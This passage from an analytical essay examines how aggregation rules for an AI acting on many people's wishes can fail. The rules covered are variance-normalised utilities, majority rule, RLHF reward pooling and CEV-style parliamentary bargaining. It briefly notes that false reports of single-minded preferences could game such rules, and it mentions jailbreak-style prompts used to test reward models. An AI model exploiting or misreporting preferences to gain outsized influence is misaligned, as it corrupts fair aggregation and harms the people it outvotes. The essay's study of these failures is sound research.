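The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose each person gets slightly more weight. If this extra weight should be equally likely to decide the outcome whoever gets it, everyone's utilities need the same average difference between pairs of options (a scaling known as MD). If it should bring everyone the same expected benefit, their utilities need equal variance. Equal variance is the only scaling that both arguments can support, and MacAskill and colleagues think it follows from the most natural version of each.

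Normalisation stops a utility monster from dominating through the intensity of its preferences, but it also removes real differences in stakes. In the town of five, Dev and Eve each have 9 points at stake between their best and worst projects, while Ana and Ben have only 3. The plain sum chooses the clinic. If everyone's utilities are scaled to equal ranges, the park wins with 3, against 2.67 for the clinic and 1.38 for the bus service. If they are scaled to equal variances, the park wins with 1.56, against 0.77 for the clinic and −2.33 for the bus service. If Dev and Eve have more at stake because they are ill, normalisation discards the reason for building a clinic.

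Shulman and Bostrom add that rules based only on the structure of preferences might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. Such rules also leave out the emotional signs people usually use to judge how strongly somebody wants something. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the true intensities of preferences may differ from the normalised ones, but suggest that a society might still prefer the normalised ones for fairness, to limit a utility monster's influence.

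### Bob, who values exactly one option

Equal-variance scaling creates another kind of dominant individual, who need not be happier than anyone else when he gets his way. Cederborg's example in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* is Bob, who gives one option the maximum utility and every other option the minimum. Ordinary people have many options close to their best and many close to their worst. If an AI maximises the sum of variance-normalised utilities, Bob can outweigh billions of them, even if they all consider his preferred option the worst.

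Cederborg gives no threshold for this. The calculation below applies the definition of equal-variance scaling to the simplest case and comes from neither his post nor the work on normalisation.

Suppose there are *M* options, all with equal weight in the variance. Before scaling, Bob's utility is 1 for his option and 0 for the rest. His average utility is 1/*M* and his variance is (1/*M*)(1 − 1/*M*), so his standard deviation is √(*M* − 1)/*M*. Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between his option and the others from 1 to *M*/√(*M* − 1), or about √*M*. A person who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a standard deviation of 1/2, so their scaled gap is 2. Bob therefore counts as much as about √*M*/2 such people.

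| Number of options | Bob's scaled gap | People he counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8 billion |

(Nobody can like exactly half of five options, but a person who likes two or three of them has a gap of 2.04, which is nearly the same.)

If *N* people all dislike Bob's option and all like some other one, he outvotes them once √*M* exceeds 2*N*, that is, once there are more than about 4*N*² options. He outvotes 100 people when there are more than 40,000 options, and 8 billion people when there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰. A design with 68 independent yes-or-no decisions has more options than that.

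Cederborg imagines an AI choosing which AI should succeed it. Each human has a delegate with between zero and 10²⁰ votes over what the successor does. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to assign votes to just two of the delegates.

Adding options here changes the scores themselves, unlike in the optimiser's curse. Bob's weight rises even if nobody would choose any of the new options. A committee choosing between five proposals would hardly notice that he had 1.25 votes, which helps to explain how the rule could look safe in the setting it was mainly designed for.

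The threshold of 4*N*² also assumes the most effective possible opposition. If 100 people instead each like half the options, chosen independently at random, no option pleases all of them. With 1,000 options, the most popular one is only about 32 points above average in the scaled sum. Bob's gap is also about 32, so he has a roughly even chance of winning. With 4,000 options, he wins more than 99 per cent of the time.

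Cederborg notes that MD and MADAM have the same problem. By the same kind of calculation, it is worse under both. With *M* options, Bob counts as about *M*/4 people under MD and about *M*/2 under MADAM. He could therefore outvote 8 billion people with about 32 billion options under MD, or about 16 billion under MADAM.

But Bob has to be almost perfectly indifferent to everything else. Suppose his chosen option is worth 1 to him, while his ordinary likes and dislikes give the other options a standard deviation of 0.001. Then his scaled gap can't exceed about 1,000, so he counts as at most 500 people, however many options there are. To outvote 8 billion people, the standard deviation of his other preferences would have to be less than one 16-billionth of the value of his chosen option. Anyone who minds being cold or hungry probably fails this test. Cederborg assumes that a population of billions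 includes some very unusual minds, but he gives no evidence that any are this single-minded.

A designed mind could meet the condition much more easily, and so could a false report. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about the same research on normalisation, observes that every scaling method is open to lying if it has no dictator and never picks an outcome that someone could improve on without making anyone else worse off. With a million options, anyone who convincingly pretended to have Bob's preferences would count as 500 people. Cederborg assumes flawless records, so Bob's victory in his example is clearly the fault of the rule. The usual defence of a utility monster doesn't apply either, because Bob's large number comes entirely from the scaling and nothing in the example shows that he gains more than a single opponent loses.

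### Weighting the options unevenly

Bob's advantage seems to depend on counting every slight variation as a separate option. MacAskill and colleagues propose weighting each option by a prior probability, roughly how likely it was to come up, judged before the decision-maker learned anything about the world. A planner could then give most of the weight to ordinary options and very little to strange ones.

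If Bob's option has a weight of *p*, his scaled gap is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), and he outvotes *N* united opponents when *p* is below about 1/(4*N*²). With a weight of 1 in 100, he counts as only about five people, even if there are 10²⁰ other options. Uneven weights can therefore keep a Bob with a fairly ordinary wish from outvoting a large group. But however the planner distributes the weight over *M* options, at least one option has a weight of 1/*M* or less, and a Bob who wants it has at least as much power as he would with equal weights. Uneven weighting gives the most influence to people who want the least likely options, which may include the outcomes the planner most wants to prevent.

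A planner could go further by grouping similar options and recording only each person's average utility for each group. With 1,000 equally weighted groups, someone who cared about only one of them would count as about 16 people. This works because it ignores Bob's actual preference for one exact option within a group, but it also ignores any differences within a group that matter to other people. Whoever draws the groups decides which preferences the AI can take into account.

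Normalising over more decisions would not help either. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the expected variance across all the decisions that might arise, because scaling each decision separately can lead to circular choices. Their method also lets a person have more at stake in some decisions than in others. But Bob cares only about the choice of a successor AI. If that decision had a prior probability of 1 in 100, his expected variance would be a hundred times smaller. Scaling it up to match everybody else's would make his gap ten times larger when the decision came.

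### Giving everyone the same range

Equal-range scaling sets the gap between Bob's highest and lowest utilities to 1, like everyone else's, so he counts as one person however many options there are.

MacAskill and colleagues reject this scaling because it takes no account of how a person's utilities are spread between the best and worst options. Their example is Sophie, who gives 1 per cent credence to a moral theory that forbids all lying and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism. The utilitarian theory's values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad under the strict theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the utilitarian one. She would therefore have to tell the truth even if her credence in the strict theory were only 0.000001 per cent.

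The same thing can happen between people. If four lives are at stake and a bounded utilitarian's range covers 20 billion lives, saving the four is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the common scale. Someone who divides all options into permitted and forbidden has a full point at stake, so that one person would outvote nearly 5 billion utilitarians.

The objection is strong for everyday decisions, where most people choose between options in the middle of their range, but weaker for an optimiser that can bring about almost anything. If outcomes near the top of the utilitarians' range are available, each utilitarian also has nearly a full point at stake, so the strict person counts for about as much as any one of them. Some of those outcomes probably involve no lying. Greater optimisation pressure would then reduce the damage from this fault.

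Equal ranges have another weakness, which could get worse when an optimiser has many options to choose from. Suppose the town also considers a fourth project, a waste incinerator next to Carla's house, worth −93 to her and 5 to everybody else. Carla's range grows from 5 to 100, so her preference for the park over the clinic shrinks from 1 point to 0.05. Because of this change, the clinic now beats the park by 3.62 to 3, even though the incinerator comes last with 1.56 and nobody ranked it first.

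According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every scaling method depends on other options in this way unless it has a dictator or sometimes picks an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for no one. On a council's ballot, the incinerator affects the scaling only if somebody proposes it, but an optimiser's options already include outcomes that are terrible for Carla. Under equal ranges, the worse those outcomes are for her, the less her ordinary preferences count.

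## Majority rule when nothing restrains the majority

Counting votes avoids the trouble with summing utilities because it never compares one person's gain with another's. A utility monster gets one vote, just like Bob. But a majority vote gives a whim the same weight as a desperate need, as the town's choice of the park showed. An optimiser that follows majorities can find outcomes that leave the losing side far worse off than the park left Dev and Eve.

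### A mild preference shared by 51 per cent

An option that beats every other option in a one-on-one vote is a Condorcet winner. A rule meets the Condorcet criterion if it always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. In the town, the park is the Condorcet winner.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* applies this criterion to a powerful AI that acts on the wishes of billions of people. In Cederborg's example, 51 per cent of them form a solid majority, meaning they agree on every question put to the rule. They would slightly prefer, other things being equal, that the AI hurt everybody else as much as possible. That outcome beats every other by 51 to 49, so any rule that meets the criterion has to choose it.

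Suppose 51 people in a group of 100 would each gain 0.01 from harming the other 49, who would each lose 100. The total gain is 0.51 and the total loss is 4,900, about 9,600 times as large. The vote would be the same if each member of the majority gained only 0.0001, because majority rule uses only the direction of each preference.

The pleasure the majority gains from further harm could also shrink quickly as the harm gets worse. Suppose each doubling of the harm adds only half as much pleasure as the doubling before it. The majority would still prefer the greater harm, so majority rule would lead to the worst harm the AI can inflict. A council's ballot might offer one or two levels of harm, and the worst of them would probably be mild by comparison.

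Scott Garrabrant has proposed a version of the criterion in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes, but the winning lottery still hurts the minority with certainty. A lottery that hurts the minority with probability *q* is worth 0.01*q* to each member of the majority, so they prefer certain harm to a 90 per cent chance of it. Mixing in any other outcome would also make the lottery worse for them, because they rank every other outcome lower.

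In ordinary politics, the burden or risk of enforcing the plan would stop them. A loss of more than 0.01 each would be enough, as would a chance above about one in 10,000 that the plan would backfire and leave each of them worse off by 100. A powerful AI could remove both the burden and the risk. Cederborg notes that settling votes by chance would restore some of the risk, though that remedy has its own faults.

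### How solid the majority has to be

A majority that agrees on every question must also agree on how to divide any resources. If its members also want things for themselves, the minority can break the majority up. The 49 could offer two of the 51 a payment worth 1 each to drop the plan. Those two would lose 0.01 and gain 1, and the new proposal would win by 51 to 49. People who face a loss of 100 would pay far more than that.

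The example therefore requires a majority whose members can't be tempted away by a better deal. Cederborg suggests this could happen if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. That seems a demanding condition for a group of four billion. But the minority isn't necessarily safe if the majority breaks up. The 49 people left out of the new deal could make a counter-offer to some of those in it, and others could then offer better terms. If every deal can lose to another, there is no Condorcet winner and the criterion doesn't apply.

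### When every option can lose

In a model that the political scientist Richard McKelvey analysed in 1976, each voter has a favourite point in a space of two or more issues, such as the tax rate and the size of the army, and prefers points closer to it. Usually no point is stable against every majority, because stability requires an almost perfect balance of voters on opposite sides. McKelvey proved that without a stable point, a chain of proposals connects any outcome to any other, and each proposal beats the one before it in a majority vote. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore lead the voters almost anywhere.

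The same thing can happen when three people divide 100 units of money. Each votes for whichever proposal gives them more.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Carla | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ana and Ben |
| Second proposal | 0 | 99 | 1 | Ben and Carla |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 2 | Ana and Carla |

After three majority votes, all three voters are much worse off than at the start, and 97 units have been wasted. They would all vote to return to the starting division, but the chair doesn't offer them that option.

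The trick fails if the voters know the whole agenda and look ahead. Ben can see that voting for his 99 would lead to a final vote that leaves him with nothing, so he and Ana reject the second proposal. They get 50 each and Carla gets nothing, so foresight prevents the collective disaster but doesn't protect the person outside the winning pair.

An AI that acted for well-informed people would presumably let them look ahead, so McKelvey's result is more of a danger for a system that keeps a current best plan and replaces it whenever a majority prefers a rival. The order in which rivals come up then has the same effect as the chair's agenda, and a fast search can try far more rivals than a committee could. A designer could avoid the wandering by giving every option a fixed score, as developers of language models do when they fit one reward model to the choices of many raters.

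### How training enlarges a majority

The calculation for flattering answers works for any majority. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap between the two scores is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so training under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies the odds of A by (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/λ). If A and B are equally likely at the start, the trained model's share of A answers is therefore

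*p*^(1/λ) / (*p*^(1/λ) + (1 − *p*)^(1/λ)).

| KL penalty, λ | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5% | 55% | 75% |
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the model's answers match the raters' split. A stronger penalty moves them closer to an even split, while a weaker one turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that with no penalty, a 51–49 split among raters leads the model to give the majority's answer every time.

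Near-unanimity may be harmless when raters disagree about tone, but it matters more on contested moral questions. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and others that language models often put more than 99 per cent of their probability on the dominant opinion. The formula could explain that pattern, but so could a starting model that already leaned heavily towards that opinion.

Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on lopsided starting models. They call it preference collapse when a trained model barely reflects one side's preferences, and they trace it to the KL penalty, which preserves the starting model's leanings. Suppose the starting model gives answer A in 99 per cent of cases, but 60 per cent of raters prefer B. At λ = 1, the trained model gives B in only about 1.5 per cent of cases. In this example the majority loses out, so preference collapse is a different problem from majority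 rule.

They looked for lopsided starting points in two fairly small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they drew two random answers to the same prompt, the starting model usually assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect length is responsible, because a model multiplies the probabilities of successive pieces of text, so longer answers tend to be less likely. This is weak evidence that models lose whole viewpoints, because the comparison is between two exact wordings and a model can express the same view in thousands of other ways.

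As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety, chosen so that a 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 split in answers. The plain version produced some unnatural text, including one answer that just repeated the word "thank", so they adjusted it to favour answers to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. The mismatch between the trained model's choices and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

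Matching the raters' split is not always a sensible aim. If 40 per cent of raters believe something false, a model that matched their split would repeat it 40 per cent of the time. An AI that matched the split in Cederborg's example would still choose to hurt the minority 51 per cent of the time.

### Why pooled training works like a Borda count

With only two answers, the reward model scores the one that most raters prefer higher. With more, the result can differ from majority rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, which it defines as the average probability that people prefer an answer to another. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons that cover all pairs equally often.

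The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, the reward model predicts that each answer will win as many comparisons as it actually won. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so answers that won more comparisons must have higher scores.

A Borda count considers only how each person ranks the answers, not how strongly they prefer one to another. If someone already ranks an answer last, making it a thousand times worse for them doesn't change its score. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that pooled training therefore gives less weight to very high and very low utilities than an average of utilities would. They think this can be good or bad depending on the case, since a rule that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

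Their example of the bad case is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 50 for the other 20 per cent. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 9.2, but 80 per cent of users prefer an answer that leaves it out. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time, training with λ = 0.1 reduces that to about one answer in a million.

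The Borda count can also protect a minority that a Condorcet rule would sacrifice. Suppose 100 people rank 102 options: hurting the minority, leaving it alone, and 100 ways of wasting everybody's resources. The 51 people in the majority rank hurting the minority first, leaving it alone second, and the wasteful options below. The 49 people in the minority rank being left alone first and being hurt last. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option it beats in each person's ranking, so hurting the minority gets 5,151 points and leaving it alone gets 10,049. The number of options the minority ranks between being left alone and being hurt serves as a rough measure of how much it has to lose.

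This protection depends on which options are on the list. If 100 levels of harm replace the wasteful options and the single harm, the majority ranks them from worst to mildest and the minority ranks them in reverse. The worst harm then gets 5,100 points and leaving the minority alone gets 4,900, so the harm wins. An optimiser that generates its own options could produce either list.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, to show where raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13 per cent, with little loss of accuracy in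 judging helpfulness. Developers using the method still have to decide whose objections should count.

### How much average utility the votes can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much worse off people can be when a method learns from comparisons instead of utilities. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. If the distortion is 2, people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

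In the model, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose with some randomness. A person who values one answer above another by *d* picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)). The larger β is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 4.6, a person whose utilities for two answers are 1 and 0 picks the worse one 1 per cent of the time.

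This randomness makes the votes partly reflect each voter's stakes. Suppose the harm in Cederborg's example lowers the utility of each member of the minority by 1 and raises that of each member of the majority by 0.0001, which keeps the proportions the same as before. At β = 4.6, the minority votes against the harm 99 per cent of the time, while the majority votes almost at random. The harm gets only about 26 per cent of the votes. It would win only if β were above about 39,000.

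So noise that looks like a measurement error in one person's record can protect a minority when a method pools many records. Cederborg assumes that every preference is recorded perfectly, which removes this protection. The noise may also be weaker than the model implies. Someone with a slight preference between two soups would hesitate, but someone with a slight but clear dislike of a group might vote against it every time.

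Even noisy votes leave out much of the information about people's utilities. Suppose 19 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 81 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 4.6, every comparison comes out almost exactly 50–50. A has an average utility of about 0.19 and the others have about 0.08, but the votes don't distinguish A from the rest. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.34 at this β.

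Standard training does worse. If nothing limits how far the trained model can move from the starting model, standard training amounts to a Borda count, and the formulas give a distortion between 3.1 and 5.5 at β = 4.6. If developers limit that distance, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Gölz and colleagues show this with three answers, A, B and C, and β = 10. Almost everybody values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but about one person in 2,200 values B at 1 and the other two at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C, so the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. A beats C 3.5 times in 10,000 and B beats C 5 times in 10,000, so B gets a higher score than A, although A wins 73 per cent of direct comparisons between them.

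This can do harm only when the trained model is unable to give answer C, for example because the starting model almost never gives C and the limit on the KL divergence keeps the trained model from giving it much more often. Training then selects B rather than A, and average utility is about 220 times lower than it would have been with A. In the same construction at β = 4.6, average utility is lower by a factor of only about 2.

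This example shows that a pooled score can serve almost nobody, but it is not a case of majority domination, because the favourite of a tiny minority wins. It also needs comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's output, since C has to appear more than 3,000 times as often as A or B. Developers often collect comparisons on the starting model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur in that case.

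Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem because it doesn't use a single score. It looks for a way of answering, possibly a random mixture of answers, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any rival within the same KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the best possible bound, so at β = 4.6 it is at most 2.34, with or without a KL limit. This is because the method's result wins at least half the time against the rival with the highest average utility, and by their formula, nothing can do that if the rival's average utility is more than 2.34 times its own.

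Nash learning is nevertheless a Condorcet method. If one answer beats every other and the model is free to move to it, the model gives that answer every time, so with sharp enough choices Nash learning would hurt the minority in Cederborg's example. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it weakens as β rises. At β = 39,000 it allows a loss by a factor of about 19,500, and the loss in the example is a factor of about 9,600. Gölz and colleagues add that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population well.

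### An experiment that optimised for votes

Some evidence suggests that a system trained to win majorities can treat people reasonably. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) used reinforcement learning to design a redistribution rule for a four-player investment game. One player started with 10 coins and the other three each started with between 2 and 10. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players. After playing under two rules, the players voted for the one they would rather use again.

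The researchers trained simulated players to behave and vote like people who had played the game. They then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players, and tested it on new human players. The rule won majorities against three alternatives: returning to each player the proceeds of their own contribution, dividing the fund equally, and paying players according to the share of their endowment they had contributed. The winning rule was most similar to the third alternative, but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment.

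The test on new people was important because a search for votes from simulated players will also select for mistakes in the simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cautions that reinforcement learning's successes have relied on accurate simulators. The rule's success with human voters shows that such mistakes did not ruin it in this small game.

The game also restrains the majority by making it depend on the minority's contributions, whereas the majority in Cederborg's example needs nothing from its victims. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins, the other three have 4 each, and everybody contributes half. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and an equal division gives each player 4.4. The three poorer players could vote to exclude the rich one and take 5.9 each. But if the rich player then stopped contributing, the fund would grow only to 9.6 and they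 would get 3.2 each, so they do better by giving the rich player a reason to keep contributing.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They chose endowments in which disadvantaged players often outnumbered the advantaged one, as in many real societies, so reducing inequality was often in the majority's interest. They suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect them in a democracy, though part of the protection would then again come from outside the vote.

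### Would an informed majority care?

Defenders of majority rule can reply that people who understood the consequences of their votes would not inflict a loss of 100 on anybody for a gain of 0.01. The 49 people in the minority lose 4,900 in total, so members of the majority would reject this trade if they gave each of those people's welfare more than 1/490,000 of the weight they gave their own. Even a voter who considered only the average loss, and ignored how many people suffered it, would need a weight of only slightly more than 1/10,000.

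Cederborg's example therefore requires a majority that is mildly hostile, not just indifferent, because its members still find the harm slightly nice after taking into account any sympathy they feel. That makes the example less likely than "mild preference" suggests. Better information would also reduce hostility based on false beliefs, such as a belief that the minority is planning an attack, but it would not change the mind of somebody who knows the facts and thinks the minority deserves to suffer.

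Weak sympathy protects people much better from pointless cruelty than from theft. Suppose the majority can divide all resources as it likes, everyone has logarithmic utility, and each member of the majority gives the minority's average welfare a hundredth of the weight they give their own. Each person in the minority would then get about 2 per cent of an equal share. That might still pay for a comfortable life if the AI had made the world enormously rich, but at present levels of wealth it would mean destitution.

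The result also depends on the question raters answer. The students in the Pell Grant example may be willing to skip a paragraph that helps somebody else go to college, but the company asked them which answer they preferred for themselves, so the data didn't include that willingness. Asking raters which answer would be best for all users might change the result, but they would need to know how other people live, and majorities are often wrong about that.

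Majorities have sometimes protected people who had no vote, as when men voted to give women the vote. But to rely on this, we would need the protection to hold for every minority whose treatment the optimiser can change. Suppose a majority has a 99 per cent chance of protecting any given minority, independently of the others. If the treatment of three minorities is put to a ballot, the chance that all three are safe is 97 per cent. If an optimiser can change the treatment of 1,000, the chance that all are safe is about one in 23,000. In reality the chances are probably not independent, because people who sympathise with one minority tend to sympathise with others, so extending the optimiser's reach to more minorities adds less danger than in this example.

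## Bargaining rules and people who want to harm others

Under majority rule, a minority that faces a terrible loss can't protect itself unless it has something the majority wants. Bargaining gives every group something to trade, because people who care little about one decision can give way on it in return for support on another. Some bargaining rules also avoid comparing one person's utility with another's, so a utility monster gains no advantage from the size of its utilities. But what people will concede depends on what they expect to happen if bargaining fails, and they will concede a great deal to avoid something horrible.

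### Coherent extrapolated volition and its parliament

In Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI works out what each living human would want if they knew everything it knows, could consider every argument as fast as the AI can, and understood and controlled themselves better. It then does whatever most of them would want.

For a single person, Arbital compares this to bringing lemonade to a friend who asked for orange juice, when the fridge has only lemonade. For billions of people, the AI also needs a way to settle disagreements. The page suggests a "parliamentary model", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In the CEV version, delegates represent people instead of moral theories, and a delegate can use most of its influence on the decision its person cares about most. If few people would gain much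 from hurting animals, for example, a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

The delegates bargain as if a lottery will settle the final vote, so that an option with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning. Such a lottery would amount to choosing one delegate at random and doing what that delegate wants, which is called the random-dictator baseline. Cederborg notes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that nobody holds the lottery. Acting as if it were real forces majorities to negotiate, because a bloc of 51 per cent that was certain to win would have no reason to. Cederborg considers a parliament that votes only once, on which successor AI to build, because separate votes on separate decisions can lead to circular choices.

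### How a wish to do harm earns concessions

Cederborg's objection to this parliament has five steps.

1. Every delegate represents its person perfectly, so there is no measurement error.
2. A small group of fanatics believes that everyone else deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. They sincerely want this and are not bluffing to get a better deal.
3. Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the worst punishment. The other delegates have to treat those votes as a real chance that it will happen.
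4. The fanatics would accept a milder punishment for certain in place of a small chance of the worst one.
5. The other delegates also prefer the milder punishment to that chance, so most of them vote for it.

The AI then carries out the milder punishment, although the lottery that frightened the delegates was never going to take place. This punishment could still be appalling, since it only has to be far less bad than something else the AI could think of.

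The concession could also be resources or influence. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines Bill, who thinks that every other human deserves to suffer. The more serious the harm Bill wants to inflict on everyone, the more he can demand in return for giving it up.

The same rule is fairly safe in the setting Bostrom designed it for. A moral theory could require that rival theories suffer, but someone weighing several theories is unlikely to believe one like that. The rule is riskier when applied to billions of people, because some of them will almost certainly want others to suffer. This flaw went unnoticed for years, and *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* reports that another AI proposal from 2023 has related problems because it uses similar rules.

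### How small the group can be

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023, and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If getting nothing counts as 0, the best outcome is worth 1 and hell is worth −100. For everyone outside the group, the random-dictator baseline is then worth

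0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

Yudkowsky writes that a hostile 1 per cent can "steal the entire future". The other 99 per cent would be better off with nothing at all than in hell, so they would let the hostile group use all the resources in exchange for not creating it.

More generally, let *s* be the group's share of the population and *h* the size of the harm relative to the best outcome. The baseline is worth (1 − *s*) − *sh*, or 1 − *s*(1 + *h*), to everyone else. If their utility is proportional to the resources they keep, they would give up as much as *s*(1 + *h*) of the future to avoid the baseline. A group of 1 per cent that wishes nobody harm (*h* = 0) can get at most 1 per cent of the future. At *h* = 10 it can get up to 11 per cent, and at *h* = 50 up to 51 per cent. Everyone else would give up everything once *s* exceeds 1/(1 + *h*).

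| Size of the harm, *h* | Share of people needed | Number of people out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion |
| 10 | 9.1% | 727 million |
| 100 | 0.99% | 79 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 8,000 |
| 8 billion | 0.00000001% | 1 |

The problem also arises in small groups. One reader of Cederborg's 2023 post suggested an example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Under the formula, the other four would give up all the cake if a spanking was more than four times as bad as the cake was good.

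Optimisation pressure affects the result through *h*. If the worst thing a town council could do to its residents were only as bad as its best project is good, the threshold would be half the voters being hostile. An AI that can find much worse outcomes lowers that threshold, even if nobody becomes more hostile and the AI never carries out the worst outcome.

But a stronger optimiser can also find better outcomes, which matters because *h* is a ratio. If the AI could make lives as good as it could make them bad, *h* would be 1 and a group of 1 per cent could get at most 2 per cent of the future. This is conceivable for digital minds, since Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could design them without evolution's bias towards intense pain. For humans as they are now, bad outcomes probably keep getting worse long after good ones have stopped getting much better, as Chappell argued about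 suffering. The threshold therefore probably falls as optimisers become more powerful, though nobody has measured how fast.

When *h* is far above the threshold, everyone else would accept real harm. With a hostile group of 1 per cent and *h* = 10,000, the baseline is worth −99.01 to everyone else, so they would prefer a certain harm of up to 99. Whether the fanatics would accept that depends on how they value harm. If they value it at the square root of its size, a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 is worth as much to them as a certain harm of 1, and both sides would prefer any certain harm between 1 and 99 to the baseline. If they value it in proportion to its size, they would insist on at least 100 and there would be no deal. Since the lottery isn't real, the 99 per cent would presumably then win the vote. A deal therefore requires the fanatics to be willing to compromise, which is why the fourth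 step of the argument matters.

### Nash bargaining and the disagreement point

The formula gives the most that everyone else would concede. How much they do concede depends on the bargaining rule. The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, the outcome the bargainers assume will follow if they fail to agree, and selects the outcome that maximises the product of everybody's gains over that point. Changing the unit of one person's utility scale doesn't change which outcome is selected, so the rule doesn't require comparing utility between people.

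Suppose 100 people bargain over resources worth 1. Bill gets a share *x*, and the other 99 use the rest for something they all want, which is worth 1 − *x* to each of them. If the disagreement point is that everybody gets nothing, the product of the gains is *x*(1 − *x*)⁹⁹. This is highest when *x* is 0.01, so Bill gets 1 per cent, however much he wants to hurt the others.

Now suppose the disagreement point is the random-dictator baseline. If Bill were dictator, he would take all the resources, which are worth 1 to him, and inflict a harm of *h* on everyone else because he mildly prefers to. The baseline is worth 0.01 to Bill and 0.99 − 0.01*h* to each of the others. Maximising the product of the gains gives Bill a share of 0.01 + 0.0001*h*.

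| Size of the harm, *h* | Bill's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 9,900 | 100% |

At *h* = 100, Bill gets 2 per cent, although the others would have given up everything. Nash's rule protects them because the product includes 99 gains for them and only one for Bill. If they bargained as a single party, the product would contain two gains and Bill would get 51 per cent. Yudkowsky's calculation therefore gives an upper limit on what a hostile group can get without causing harm, and a designer could choose a rule under which it gets much less. But Bill's share still rises in proportion to *h* from the same starting point, so a strong enough optimiser would raise it to 100 per cent under Nash's rule too.

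A designer could avoid this by using the world without the AI as the disagreement point. Bill can do little harm there because he has no powerful AI. But this protects existing advantages. Suppose Ana has 1 unit of resources, Dev has 9, both have logarithmic utility, and an AI could raise their combined resources to 100. Nash's rule would give Ana about 36 and Dev about 64, because Dev has less to gain from a deal and can hold out for more. Somebody would have to decide whether that is fair. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly argues that people would justifiably object if a dictator who wants to be fair redistributed everything equally, and also if the dictator did nothing.

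### How many people would want this?

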